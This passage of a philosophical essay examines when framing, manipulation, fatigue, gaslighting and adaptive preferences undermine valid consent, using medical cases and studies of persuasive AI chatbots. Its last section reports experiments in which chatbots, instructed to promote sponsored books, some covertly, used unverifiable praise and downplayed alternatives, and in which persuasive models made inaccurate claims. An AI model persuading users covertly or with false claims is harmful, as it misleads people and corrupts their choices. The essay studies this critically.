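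If a surgeon gave 100 patients the survival figures, about 75 would consent to surgery. At least 17 of those 75, or nearly a quarter, would have chosen radiation if he had given them the death figures instead. He could not tell which patients these were. The experiment cannot identify such people either, because each volunteer saw only one version, and showing them the other afterwards would not reveal what they would have chosen if they had seen it first.

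Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with Italian students and found an even larger gap, but they suspected that the death figures had confused people. In the original text, 10 of 100 surgery patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. The 32 include the first 10, but a reader might add all three numbers and get 108 deaths among 100 patients. Some of the students did this and complained about it. Macchi and Zulato therefore wrote a new version in which 10 die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years.

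| Experiment | Chose surgery after survival figures | Chose surgery after death figures | Smallest share swayed by wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1982 | 75% | 58% | 17% |
| First repeat, 150 students | 81.3% | 20.0% | 61.3% |
| Second repeat, 90 students | 64.4% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| New wording, 90 students | 73.3% | 71.1% | 2.2% |

With the new wording, the gap almost disappeared. Wording could still have affected some people's choices, since switches in opposite directions cancel out. A third experiment supports the idea that people had misread the numbers. Macchi and Zulato gave 430 people only the death figures, in different formats. With the original wording, 51.8% thought the numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4% with the new wording. Many people who chose radiation after reading the original text said they did so for its long-term benefit, although more patients survive five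 years after surgery. Macchi and Zulato accept that other explanations are possible, partly because people may invent their reasons after choosing.

If they are right, the most famous medical framing effect arose largely because people weighed the treatments using the wrong figures. A patient who agreed to radiation because she thought surgery killed everyone would have misunderstood her choice, and on many accounts of informed consent this is already a reason to doubt her consent was valid.

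Other studies have also found framing effects, and bad arithmetic is unlikely to explain them all. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which people chose between a more effective treatment and a less toxic one. People who read only the negative figures found the more effective treatment less attractive than people who read the positive figures or both. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that people were more inclined to choose surgery after seeing survival figures, or both survival and death figures, than after seeing death figures alone. In both studies, people who saw both kinds of figures chose much like those who saw only the positive ones. This suggests that seeing only the negative figures led people away from the choice they would make when fully informed.

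### Can consent depend on a choice of words?

Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that framing effects undermine consent. Director sets out Hanna's argument in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* in order to reject it. Hanna finds it hard to believe that a surgeon's permission to operate could depend on something as trivial as how he asked the question. A patient who agrees on hearing the survival rate, but would have refused on hearing the death rate, has consented under one relevant description of the surgery and is disposed to refuse under another. One can therefore argue either that she has waived her right or that she has kept it. Hanna responds by doubting that consent matters as much as people think, and he would let doctors use framing to steer patients towards the medically better option.

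Eric Chwang agrees with Hanna that framing undermines consent in medicine, but he thinks doctors should try to remove the bias instead of using it. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* gives him some support. It found that teaching statistics weakened framing effects among students in Argentina, though less consistently among qualified doctors in training. But a patient with a new cancer diagnosis is unlikely to get such training before she decides on treatment. Director also doubts there is any neutral way to inform her. A doctor who gives both figures still has to say one first, and the order can affect her choice.

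Director's own view is that framing does not undermine consent, in medicine or anywhere else. Hanna's argument seems to rely on the principle that consent is invalid if it depended on an arbitrary influence. Director imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad special because she would have ordered the steak if he had mentioned that instead. Her order depended on what he happened to mention, but he should still respect her choice. Hanna could restrict the principle to influences that ought not to matter to the decision. Director replies that people would then lose their say over their own affairs whenever they were irrational, which is paternalistic.

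The waiter example is a good reply to the paradox about waiving and keeping a right. Consent is an act, and the patient has performed it once. That she would refuse under another description does not mean she has refused, just as the customer has not ordered a steak. The charge of paternalism is less convincing, because a surgeon who doubts a patient's agreement and asks her again, giving the figures in another form, hardly overrides her. He would override her if he treated her refusal as invalid and operated anyway.

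Director also argues that framing cannot be deceptive, because the two versions are logically equivalent and so contain the same information. Macchi and Zulato's experiments cast doubt on this. Their two versions were also logically equivalent, yet about half the people who read the original death figures thought the numbers were wrong. A doctor who knew that patients misread a set of figures, and used those figures to get their agreement, would be rather like the osteopath who kept quiet about the danger to Diego's neck. Director's claim is safe only for wordings that people understand equally well.

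In Ms Jackson's case, Dr Rasmussin used the death rate to talk her out of a treatment she would have wanted. Director considers a "substantive" view of autonomy, on which a choice is autonomous if it fits the person's desires. On this view, the doctor undermined her autonomy by steering her away from what she wanted, not by the framing as such. This would be an awkward rule for consent, because the same sentence, with the same effect, would leave one patient's consent valid and another's invalid depending on which treatment suited them better. People can validly agree to things that are bad for them, so a poor fit with someone's desires should not be enough to invalidate their consent.

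A more practical consideration favours Director. If framing invalidated consent, it would presumably also invalidate refusal, since the people who said no would have said yes to different wording. At least 17 people in every 100 would then be unable to make a valid choice either way. As the surgeon cannot tell who they are, he would have to distrust all 100 decisions or accept them all. This is a strong reason not to build a rule on the mere fact that wording made the difference, though it doesn't prove that each of the 17 gives valid consent.

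### Is bypassing too common to invalidate consent?

The same difficulty arises outside medicine. In *Sensory-based hacking and consent*, Pruss (2025) imagines offering someone a business deal while wearing a shirt whose colour unconsciously reminds her of an excellent business partner who has died. She accepts the deal, which she would otherwise have found dubious. Her consent may seem invalid if he chose the shirt for this purpose, but people also wear coloured shirts without any such plan, and someone may accept a deal because she has just had a good lunch. If influences like these invalidate consent, a great deal of ordinary consent is in doubt.

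Pruss tentatively suggests sorting cases by how rational the consent was. If someone's consent is rational given her reasons, perhaps the shirt doesn't matter much. If it is neither rational nor irrational, the shirt may undermine it. Consent can be irrational and still valid, as when a patient chooses very painful surgery to live one more day. But when consent is irrational, Pruss thinks it even more plausible that the manipulation undermines it.

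Pruss's classification would let much consent count as valid, but it does not clearly settle the case of the hypnotised Jane. The operation may well be a sensible choice for her, and her consent would then be rational in the sense that she had good reasons for it. But she did not sign because of those reasons. If "in a way that is rational" means that the reasons moved her, Pruss can say that her consent was not rational. He could not then say so easily that the shirt is harmless whenever the deal is good, because the shirt, rather than the terms, may have moved the buyer.

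Choices that are neither rational nor irrational are harder to judge. The choice between surgery and radiation is probably one of them, because a sensible person could either accept a higher risk now for better odds in five years or decline to. Choosing between two similar sofas is another. If arbitrary influence undermines consent in such cases, then consent is weakest where people are free to choose either option, and chance influences would undermine it as much as deliberate ones.

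Noggle argues in his encyclopedia entry that although people cannot avoid all non-rational influence, this does not by itself entitle anyone to use it on them deliberately. He is answering those who think that because doctors have to describe risks in one form or another, they can't be doing anything wrong if they pick the form that works best. In his example, Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse what he did.

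Director replies that if Jones has to bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or helpfully, so the story shows only that doctors should not use framing to steer patients into harm. This may be right about which frame a doctor should choose when every available frame will sway the patient. But the rival would have a complaint against Jones even if the job was dreadful and neither of them knew it, because Jones decided for him whether he would get to the interview.

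The subway story is about whether the influence was wrong, but consent could be valid even if the influence was wrong. The same words have the same effect on a patient whether her surgeon uses them out of habit or because he has read about framing. What the other party knows can affect whether consent is valid, as it did with Diego's osteopath, but a surgeon who gives a clear survival rate is not hiding a danger. Noggle's reply therefore undermines the excuse that some influence was unavoidable, but it does not show that deliberate framing makes consent invalid.

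It is harder to say what counts as deliberate when software chooses the wording. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of an online service and keeps those that increase some target, such as purchases. Nobody need have chosen a wording to exploit anyone, but the result is not an accident like the colour of a stranger's shirt. The encyclopedia mentions the possibility of holding the designer responsible for not taking enough care. A hospital that used an app to find which wording brought in the most signatures could hardly plead that it had to use some wording. It would also know more than the surgeon does, because it could see from its own records how much the signing rate rose when the wording changed.

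### Autonomy and other rights

The argument so far depends on the claim that manipulation threatens autonomy. Sarah Buss doubts this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that manipulators normally rely on their victims to make a choice, and that someone who is still choosing has not lost her autonomy. She also denies that an autonomous person would always object to being manipulated. Courtship, for instance, often involves a fair amount of manipulation, and most people would not want to be rid of it.

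The encyclopedia offers some replies that Buss's opponents could make. False beliefs can stop people from achieving the ends they have chosen, and it is reasonable to call this some loss of autonomy. Defenders of autonomy can also say that the manipulation people welcome in courtship isn't wrongful. More importantly for consent, Buss's argument doesn't cover influence that bypasses deliberation completely, as when the hypnotist does not rely on Jane to choose anything. But it does weaken the case for treating the flower, the shirt or the survival rate as if it had prevented someone from making their own decision.

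Buss thinks people can remain autonomous when they are deceived, just as they can when they are manipulated. On this view, Anne was still autonomous because she chose to buy the bicycle. But her consent was invalid, and something other than a loss of autonomy has to explain why.

Sophie Gibert's explanation of wrongful manipulation could help. She holds that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, not because of anything special about manipulation, such as a bad effect on deliberation. In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) similarly uses rights to explain why consent fails. He argues that people should not gain from violating someone's rights or threatening to, and that victims should not lose by it. If a violation brings about someone's consent, treating the consent as ineffective cancels the gain and the loss. In one of his examples, Harry burns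 Sally's newspaper, so she doesn't find out that house prices have crashed, and she then pays too much for his house. Her consent to the sale is ineffective because he kept her ignorant by violating her property rights.

Hyams suggests that a violation brings about consent in the relevant sense only if it makes the consent involuntary. It can do this by changing a person's options or beliefs, or by altering their mental state so that they consent without making a reasoned decision. He gives the example of a man who comes home shaken after a stranger attacks him in the street. His partner comforts him, and they have sex, which neither would have wanted that evening otherwise. The attack helped to cause their consent, but it would be absurd to call the consent ineffective.

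Hypnotising Jane without her knowledge fits that last description if it violates a right. An obvious candidate is a right to mental integrity, which the encyclopedia mentions as a subject of recent work. The man who gives a passer-by a flower and asks for money seems to infringe no right. Mandava and Millum think that he still wrongs the passer-by, so Gibert would have to identify a right that he infringes or deny that he wrongs anyone. Whether framing violates a right depends on what information people are entitled to. Hyams points out that a true statement can mislead, as when a car salesman mentions a real fault in a tone that makes it sound like a routine disclaimer. If patients have a right against misleading statements, confusing death figures might infringe it, but a clear survival rate would not.

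According to the encyclopedia, Gibert's view becomes ad hoc unless there are independent reasons to believe in the rights it relies on. Adding a right not to have one's deliberation bypassed would assume that bypassing is wrong in itself, which Gibert denies, and would still leave open how much bypassing makes consent involuntary.

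## Does weakening the capacity to deliberate make consent invalid?

Bypassing concerns whether a person used her ability to weigh reasons, while capacity concerns whether she had enough of that ability. Someone who buys an ice cream on a whim doesn't deliberate, but she could have, which is part of why the seller may keep her money. A three-year-old who swaps his grandmother's ring for an ice cream could not have thought it through, and the seller has to give the ring back.

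DeGrazia and Millum treat capacity as a precondition for consent because people's right to decide what others may do to them rests on their ability to govern their own lives. That requires some ability to understand a choice and respond to reasons. Someone without that ability cannot exercise the right, even if a doctor informs her fully and nobody pressures her. Everyone with enough of this ability has the same right to decide, even if they decide badly.

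### The clinical test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, accounts of this capacity very often divide it into four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice. Jane understands the operation if she can say that it permanently closes her fallopian tubes. She appreciates it if she realises that she herself will be unable to have another child. She can reason about it if she can compare it with the implant, and she can express a choice if she can settle on one of the two and tell the surgeon. Some writers add that she must have values to decide by.

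Capacity to consent varies with the decision, so assessors at the US National Institutes of Health's Clinical Center check whether a volunteer understands the particular study he might join. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent suggests that riskier and more momentous procedures may require more capacity, so a very tired person might be able to consent to a blood test but not to sterilisation.

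Capacity is a threshold, so an influence can weaken someone's ability to deliberate without removing their capacity to consent. A glass of wine makes most people slightly worse at comparing mortgages, but it doesn't invalidate the mortgage they choose. A strong temptation doesn't prove that someone has lost the ability to think, either. Research ethicists worry about "undue inducement", where a large payment fixes a volunteer's attention on the money so that he cannot properly consider the risks. DeGrazia and Millum know of no data showing that payment worsens decisions, and the limited evidence on how volunteers perceive risk suggests that it doesn't.

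If Jane's ability to deliberate falls below what the decision requires, her consent is invalid, whoever or whatever caused the fall. If she stays above that level, she has capacity, and the influence can invalidate her consent only by undermining another condition of valid consent, usually voluntariness. Who influenced her and what they knew then matter a great deal.

### Panic that passes in an hour

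In the case where the app frightened Jane into accepting the operation within seconds, she could perhaps have recited the facts about the operation, but she could not have kept her mind on the implant long enough to compare it with the operation. DeGrazia and Millum doubt that an adult acts autonomously when heavily drugged or furiously angry, even if he can generally run his own life. Panic this strong seems no different, so her acceptance is invalid.

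Her consent would be equally invalid if nobody had set out to frighten her. Suppose she had just heard that her sister nearly died giving birth, and the news put her in the same state. She would be just as unable to decide, although nobody would have wronged her. A surgeon who sees only "accepted" on his screen doesn't have her permission, though he may not be to blame for believing that he does.

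An hour later Jane is calm. This doesn't make her earlier acceptance valid, but she can now decide again. If the surgeon asks her the next morning and she says yes, her second answer gives him permission. For an operation some weeks away, the panic therefore does little harm as long as someone asks again. A panicked donation is harder to undo, because the money has left her account by the time she calms down. The app's claim that the last surgical slot was about to go is especially damaging because it pushes her to decide before she has calmed down. In a real emergency there may be no time to wait, and doctors may have to treat a patient who cannot consent.

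If Jane's panic were milder, she could exaggerate every danger of pregnancy and still be able to compare her options. She would then have capacity, and her consent would be valid if the fear came from her sister's news. If the app had frightened her to get her to agree, its operator might have controlled her decision illegitimately, and assessing the four abilities would not show whether it had.

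### Fatigue after prolonged pressure

Tiredness seldom removes capacity. Tired parents of newborns sign leases and agree to vaccinations, and nobody thinks their consent is void. If Jane can still say what the operation does and why she wants it after forty messages in one evening, she has capacity, even if she has forgotten most of the arguments.

Jane would lack this capacity if she were tired enough to resemble a patient whom DeGrazia and Millum describe as a marginal case. Someone with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease may reason well and have settled values, yet be unable to hold enough information in mind to make a good decision on her own. Exhaustion could put Jane in a similar state for one night. If she forgot what the operation involved every time she considered the implant, she couldn't compare the two.

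Suppose Jane is less impaired than that. A nurse coming off a double shift might be just as tired and still validly consent to the same operation. If Jane's consent is flawed and the nurse's isn't, the reason must be that someone wore Jane down to get it. Under Mandava and Millum's responsibility test, Jane's consent would probably be valid, because she could have turned off her phone. That reason is less convincing if the same app also delivers her test results and appointment times.

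The hospital can't plausibly claim that it didn't know Jane was tired, since its records show when it sent each message and that she agreed at midnight. Knowing that a patient is tired doesn't invalidate her consent, since a surgeon may accept the nurse's consent knowing that the nurse is tired. But if the hospital had noticed that patients agree more readily at midnight and sent its messages then for that reason, it would be using their tiredness to control what they decide.

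A night's sleep would restore Jane's ability to compare her options if the messages stopped. Telling a person to take all the time she needs while the nagging continues only gives it more time to wear her down.

### Self-doubt that lasts

Gaslighting means making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours. Suppose an app has spent six months falsely telling Jane that she misremembers their conversations and that her objections are only anxiety. She now assumes that any conclusion she reaches alone is mistaken. She asks the app which option to choose, it recommends the operation, and she signs the consent form.

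Jane might do well on the clinical test, since she knows that the operation is permanent and can give the arguments on both sides. If the surgeon asked why she had chosen it, she would say that the app is better at these decisions than she is. Patients who leave a decision to a trusted doctor say much the same, and HIGN's *Healthcare Decision Making*, a guide for care professionals, allows capable people to delegate decisions if they confirm it explicitly. But those patients usually have some evidence that the doctor is good at his job, whereas Jane has been relying on false evidence that she is bad at making decisions.

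Jane's capacity to consent depends on whether she could still act on her own conclusions. On DeGrazia and Millum's account, a person acts autonomously only if she could have held back if she had concluded that she should. If Jane would sign even after concluding that she wanted another child, because she no longer trusts her conclusions, she fails that condition. If she would refuse, she still has capacity, and the problem with her consent is closer to deception. She has been lied to about how reliable her judgment is, so the hospital could tell her everything about the operation and still be getting her agreement through a lie.

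Here the cause matters more than it did with severe panic. If Jane still has capacity but the hospital's own app gaslit her, the hospital obtained her consent by deception, and that consent is probably invalid. If an unconnected app that the surgeon has never heard of gaslit her, philosophers would presumably disagree, as they do about third-party threats. If an honest doctor had wrongly diagnosed her with memory loss, she might doubt herself just as much, but nobody would have controlled her decision.

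An assessor who examined only how well Jane reasons could easily miss that an app had taught her to disregard her own conclusions. In *Interpersonal influences on decision-making capacity*, Ariyo, Kane and colleagues (2023) note that people regularly describe the test in England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 as cognitive, and discuss the processes it covers as internal to the person. They reviewed court judgments because it was unclear how judges dealt with the influence of other people.

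Waiting will not cure her, and a week alone with the app could make her worse. Old transcripts showing that she remembered correctly might help, and so might a sister who was there. Declaring her incapable and appointing someone else to decide would seem to confirm what the app told her. DeGrazia and Millum recommend that even people who lack capacity take part in decisions as much as they can.

### Preferences formed long before

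A person may decide calmly and capably, but on the basis of preferences that other people instilled in her years ago. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, discusses such cases in an essay for the Blog of the APA. In one, a host offers a visitor an ornament he has admired. She always wants others to have what they want, because her family punished her whenever she sought something for herself. The preference is now her own, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew thinks it still seems wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she had never offered it.

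In his other main example, a patient agrees to a risky experimental operation because her illness will stop her working and everyone from teachers to novelists has taught her that only productive lives have value. Her consent also seems "less than fully effective". The content of these preferences isn't the problem, since altruism can be admirable and people may value productivity in their own lives. Their outside origin isn't enough to undermine consent either, because nearly all preferences come from outside.

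Pettigrew thinks that strong social pressure arising from injustice is part of the explanation. But he argues that preferences formed under such pressure can still support fully effective consent, depending on the mechanism that formed them. In one of his examples, Holt has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in, still not wanting a child. Raising the child changes Holt's mind, and imaginative games that once looked dull now seem a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew holds that if Holt later agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective. He compares Holt to the mother-in-law in an example from Iris Murdoch, who thinks her son's wife is undignified until she reflects more carefully and sees that she is spontaneous.

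Holt came to value parenthood by attending to it. The host came to value giving because wanting to give was safer than pretending she wanted to, so she never had to discover anything good about giving. Pettigrew attributes the difference to how much room each mechanism leaves for free agency. Threatening people with punishment unless they have certain preferences leaves them little room to form their own. The patient had some room but lacked other ways of thinking about a life without work. Holt had to spend time with the child but was free to decide what she thought of the experience.

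One difficulty is that other people can direct someone's attention. An app that showed Jane a hundred films of women who were glad to have been sterilised would make her attend to the operation, but only to its good side. Pettigrew could reply that she lacked the resources to make up her own mind. Holt's case is also less clear than it looks, because a parent who cannot give the child back has a strong motive to find the games rewarding, and Holt might not be able to tell whether attention or that motive was the cause.

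Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, gives more weight to the injustice itself. He discusses adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited, like the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. He thinks consent matters because autonomy does, and he distinguishes two values within autonomy, sovereignty (having the last word on a matter) and nonalienation (living by one's own deep commitments). A preference falls short of nonalienation if it was shaped by a violation of the person's own rights.

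For example, a music lover learns that she will never be a great composer, turns to philosophy, and lets someone take her instruments. Her consent is valid. But if she gave up music because someone lied to her about her prospects, Enoch thinks her consent may lack its full force, even if someone other than the liar takes the instruments. Someone who took them without knowing about the lie might not be at fault. The defect is greater the more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped her preference. She might remove the defect by later making the preference her own, perhaps after she understands where it came from.

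By this criterion, an app that spent a year lying to Jane about how badly she would cope with another baby could weaken her consent to the operation, even if it never mentioned the operation. A year of honest encouragement to have a smaller family probably would not weaken it, because that would violate none of her rights.

An injustice can shape a preference without making choices based on it nonautonomous. Enoch imagines a kidnapped man who comes to love playing the piano in the room where he is held, and he requires that the injustice shape the preference "in the appropriate way", which he admits is hard to spell out. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives the example of a gay man who likes to solve his problems alone. Homophobia forces him to join an activist group, and in time he comes to prefer working with others.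 Oppression formed this preference directly, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous. Pettigrew's idea about attention could explain why, since the man learned the value of collective work by doing it.

Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether it satisfies its members' preferences, excluding any that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is unjust. Enoch says that we can usually rely on clear cases of injustice. That would deal with the lying app, but not with Pettigrew's imagined society in which women grow up somewhat altruistic, men grow up somewhat selfish, and everyone gets a role that suits them.

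Neither philosopher concludes that such consent is simply void. Enoch thinks that disregarding a person's choice may still violate her sovereignty, and that a defect in her autonomy is not in itself a reason to interfere. It is also unclear what partly effective consent would permit a surgeon to do, since he must either operate or not. Doubt about where Jane's preferences came from gives him, at most, a reason to offer her more time and other points of view.

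### Capacity as a pretext

Someone who wants to dismiss other people's choices could use these arguments to do so. A doctor who thinks that no sensible woman would choose to be sterilised at 25 can decide that a patient who wants it is too anxious to judge, or that her choice is only a product of her upbringing. If the required level of capacity rises with the stakes, he can also raise that level by judging the risks to be greater.

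The legal criteria leave some room for this. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) analysed published capacity judgments from England and Wales. Judges cited appreciation most often as their rationale, and in 42% of instances they did not link their rationales to any particular criterion in the Act. This doesn't show that the judges were prejudiced, but it is easy to say that someone fails to appreciate her situation when she merely disagrees about it.

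Enoch calls his own conclusion dangerous, but he denies that it insults anyone, because the fault lies in a person's circumstances and she remains a full agent. He adds that whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether to announce it. This is a fair defence of a philosophical theory, but it wouldn't protect a patient from a doctor who misused the theory.

A better reply is to limit how people may judge that someone lacks capacity and what they may do about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law in many Western countries presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions. Anyone who doubts a patient's capacity should therefore have to identify a particular ability that the patient lacks. HIGN tells professionals to watch for doubtful capacity in patients who consent to recommended treatment as well as in those who refuse it. A surgeon who would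 have questioned Jane's state of mind only if she had chosen the implant is assessing her choice rather than her capacity.

The usual remedy should be to pause and ask again. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a patient who asks his dentist to remove his wisdom teeth without an anaesthetic. He may not know what an extraction involves, or he may highly value genuine experiences. The dentist would not disrespect him by postponing the operation to find out, because she doesn't yet know whether his decision is autonomous. Once she knows that it is, overruling him for his own good would be disrespectful.

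If Jane's agreement is found invalid, the surgeon lacks permission to sterilise her, but nobody gains power over her body. He has no right to fit an implant instead, for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's "no" to a bodily intervention often counts even when she lacks the capacity to authorise a "yes". Still, a surgeon who keeps telling a woman to come back next month has in effect refused her, so the checks on her consent have to end at some point.

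### Is lost capacity a surer ground than bypassing?

When an influence takes away the ability that a decision requires, consent fails more clearly than it does in most cases where an influence bypasses deliberation. Capacity is already an accepted condition of consent, and applying it doesn't require knowing what caused the loss or whether any framing was deliberate. The condition also doesn't threaten ordinary decisions, because most adults have enough capacity for most of them, whereas a rule against any dependence on wording would call many of those decisions into question.

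But only a severe influence takes away that much ability, and the threshold is inexact. Someone can also lose control of a decision while still able to weigh reasons, as the hypnotised Jane did. More often, pressure leaves a person worried, tired or unsure of herself but still capable of deciding. If Jane is tired but can explain her choice, testing her capacity again will not settle whether her consent is valid, because that depends on who tired her out and why.

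## Do persuasive AI systems bypass deliberation or work through it?

Researchers have measured how far chatbots can change what people buy, what they think and what they give to charity. The experiments weren't designed to test consent, but they give some evidence of how chatbots persuade. This matters because consent is normally valid when someone agrees for good reasons, and often invalid when they agree because of a lie.

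### A chatbot that sells books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two randomised experiments with 2,012 US residents who regularly read ebooks. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored", so on average these were no better or worse than the rest. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models.

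The first experiment had three conditions. In the first, a search page listed sponsored books first, without a label. In the second, a chatbot also showed them first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. The second experiment kept those instructions and varied how open the persuasion was. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" labels beside them. The other group's chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing.

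| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the average share of those books that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

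People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so putting these books first made little difference, but persuasion made a large one. Under the same assumptions, the reasoning that gave a minimum for the survival and death figures also gives one here. Out of every 100 people who used the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot, at least 34 chose a sponsored book they would not have chosen if the chatbot had described every book neutrally. Only about 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if all 22 were among the 34, at least 12 people in 100 changed their choice without reporting any bias.

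Salvi and colleagues also coded how the chatbots described the books. The chatbots almost always used superlatives for sponsored books. They were also much more likely to link these books to the reader's tastes, and to make flattering claims about their reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue. Outright inventions, such as a non-existent award, were rare. The chatbots added caveats to their descriptions of the other books, or described them too flatly to make them appealing. These two ways of making the alternatives less attractive predicted people's choices more strongly than any kind of praise did. But the chatbots chose their tactics in response to each person, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

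### Did the buyers give valid consent?

The participants paid nothing, but a real shop could use the same chatbot to sell the books at the catalogue's average price of $7.40. There would be no reason to doubt the buyers' capacity, and they would know which book they were buying. Their choices would seem voluntary, since nobody would be threatening them, they could ask for more suggestions, and nearly four in ten participants resisted even the most effective version. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books closest to each request, so a sponsored book would usually be roughly what the buyer had asked for.

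Disclosure is the condition most likely to have failed. Someone who asks a chatbot which of five thrillers she would enjoy could reasonably expect to hear that the shop had instructed it to favour one of them. The shop knows about the instruction and has good reason to think it relevant, so by DeGrazia and Millum's standard it should tell her.

It is less clear that not disclosing sponsorship would invalidate the sale. When buyers saw a warning and labels, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance. Most buyers would therefore probably have made the same choice if they had known about the sponsorship. If disclosure matters because it stops one party from controlling another's decision, failing to disclose a fact that would not have changed the buyer's choice is a weak reason to cancel the sale.

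But the label showed only that one book was sponsored. Buyers would also want to know that the chatbot was underselling the other four, which may well have affected what they chose. A buyer who chose a book because the chatbot had invented an award for it would have the same complaint Anne had about the bicycle.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion produced genuine conviction. Before revealing the purpose of the experiment, they offered every participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and persuaded people were no more willing than others to give it up. This is some evidence that they hadn't chosen by reflex. However, someone who believed a false claim about the book would also want to keep it.

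The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion condition, compared with 1.2 points for the search page. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. The others may have been happy with their choice, but they hadn't seen a fair description of the books they turned down.

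### Debaters, canvassers and a one-pound donation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

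| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The humans had good reason to try hard, because the best performers in every group except the crowd workers could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which positions to argue and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations.

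In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI system by 21.3p.

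These donors knew what they were giving and to whom, and they could have kept the pound. Their consent therefore seems at least as valid as that of the passer-by with the flower. But a pound just received from researchers is easy to give away, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that large or regular donations might turn out differently. When they gave the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the first conversation. This doesn't matter much for a single gift, but someone who had signed up for monthly payments might by then question that decision.

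### Persuasion by volume

The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed people's opinions more.

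*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported earlier experiments with similar results, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Models instructed to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two methods from research on political persuasion did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic, extended conversation. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average.

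This result should ease the fear that chatbots would persuade people by finding their psychological weak spots, but the information the chatbots gave was often wrong. Across the study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combinations of model and method estimated to be most persuasive made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained about six claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

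The falsehoods don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers instructed one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't persuade people any better. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Whether people thought a partner had lied or made things up also had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

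Average results about persuasion can't settle whether one person's consent is valid. Suppose an app makes 22 claims to Jane about an operation, and she consents because of one false claim, that the operation is easy to reverse. True claims generally persuade people just as well, but that doesn't show that Jane's consent is valid.

### Which route did the influence take?

Some of the influence in these experiments seems to work through ordinary deliberation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI systems down, people rated the systems' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell only about half as much, as one would expect if they had been responding mainly to the arguments.

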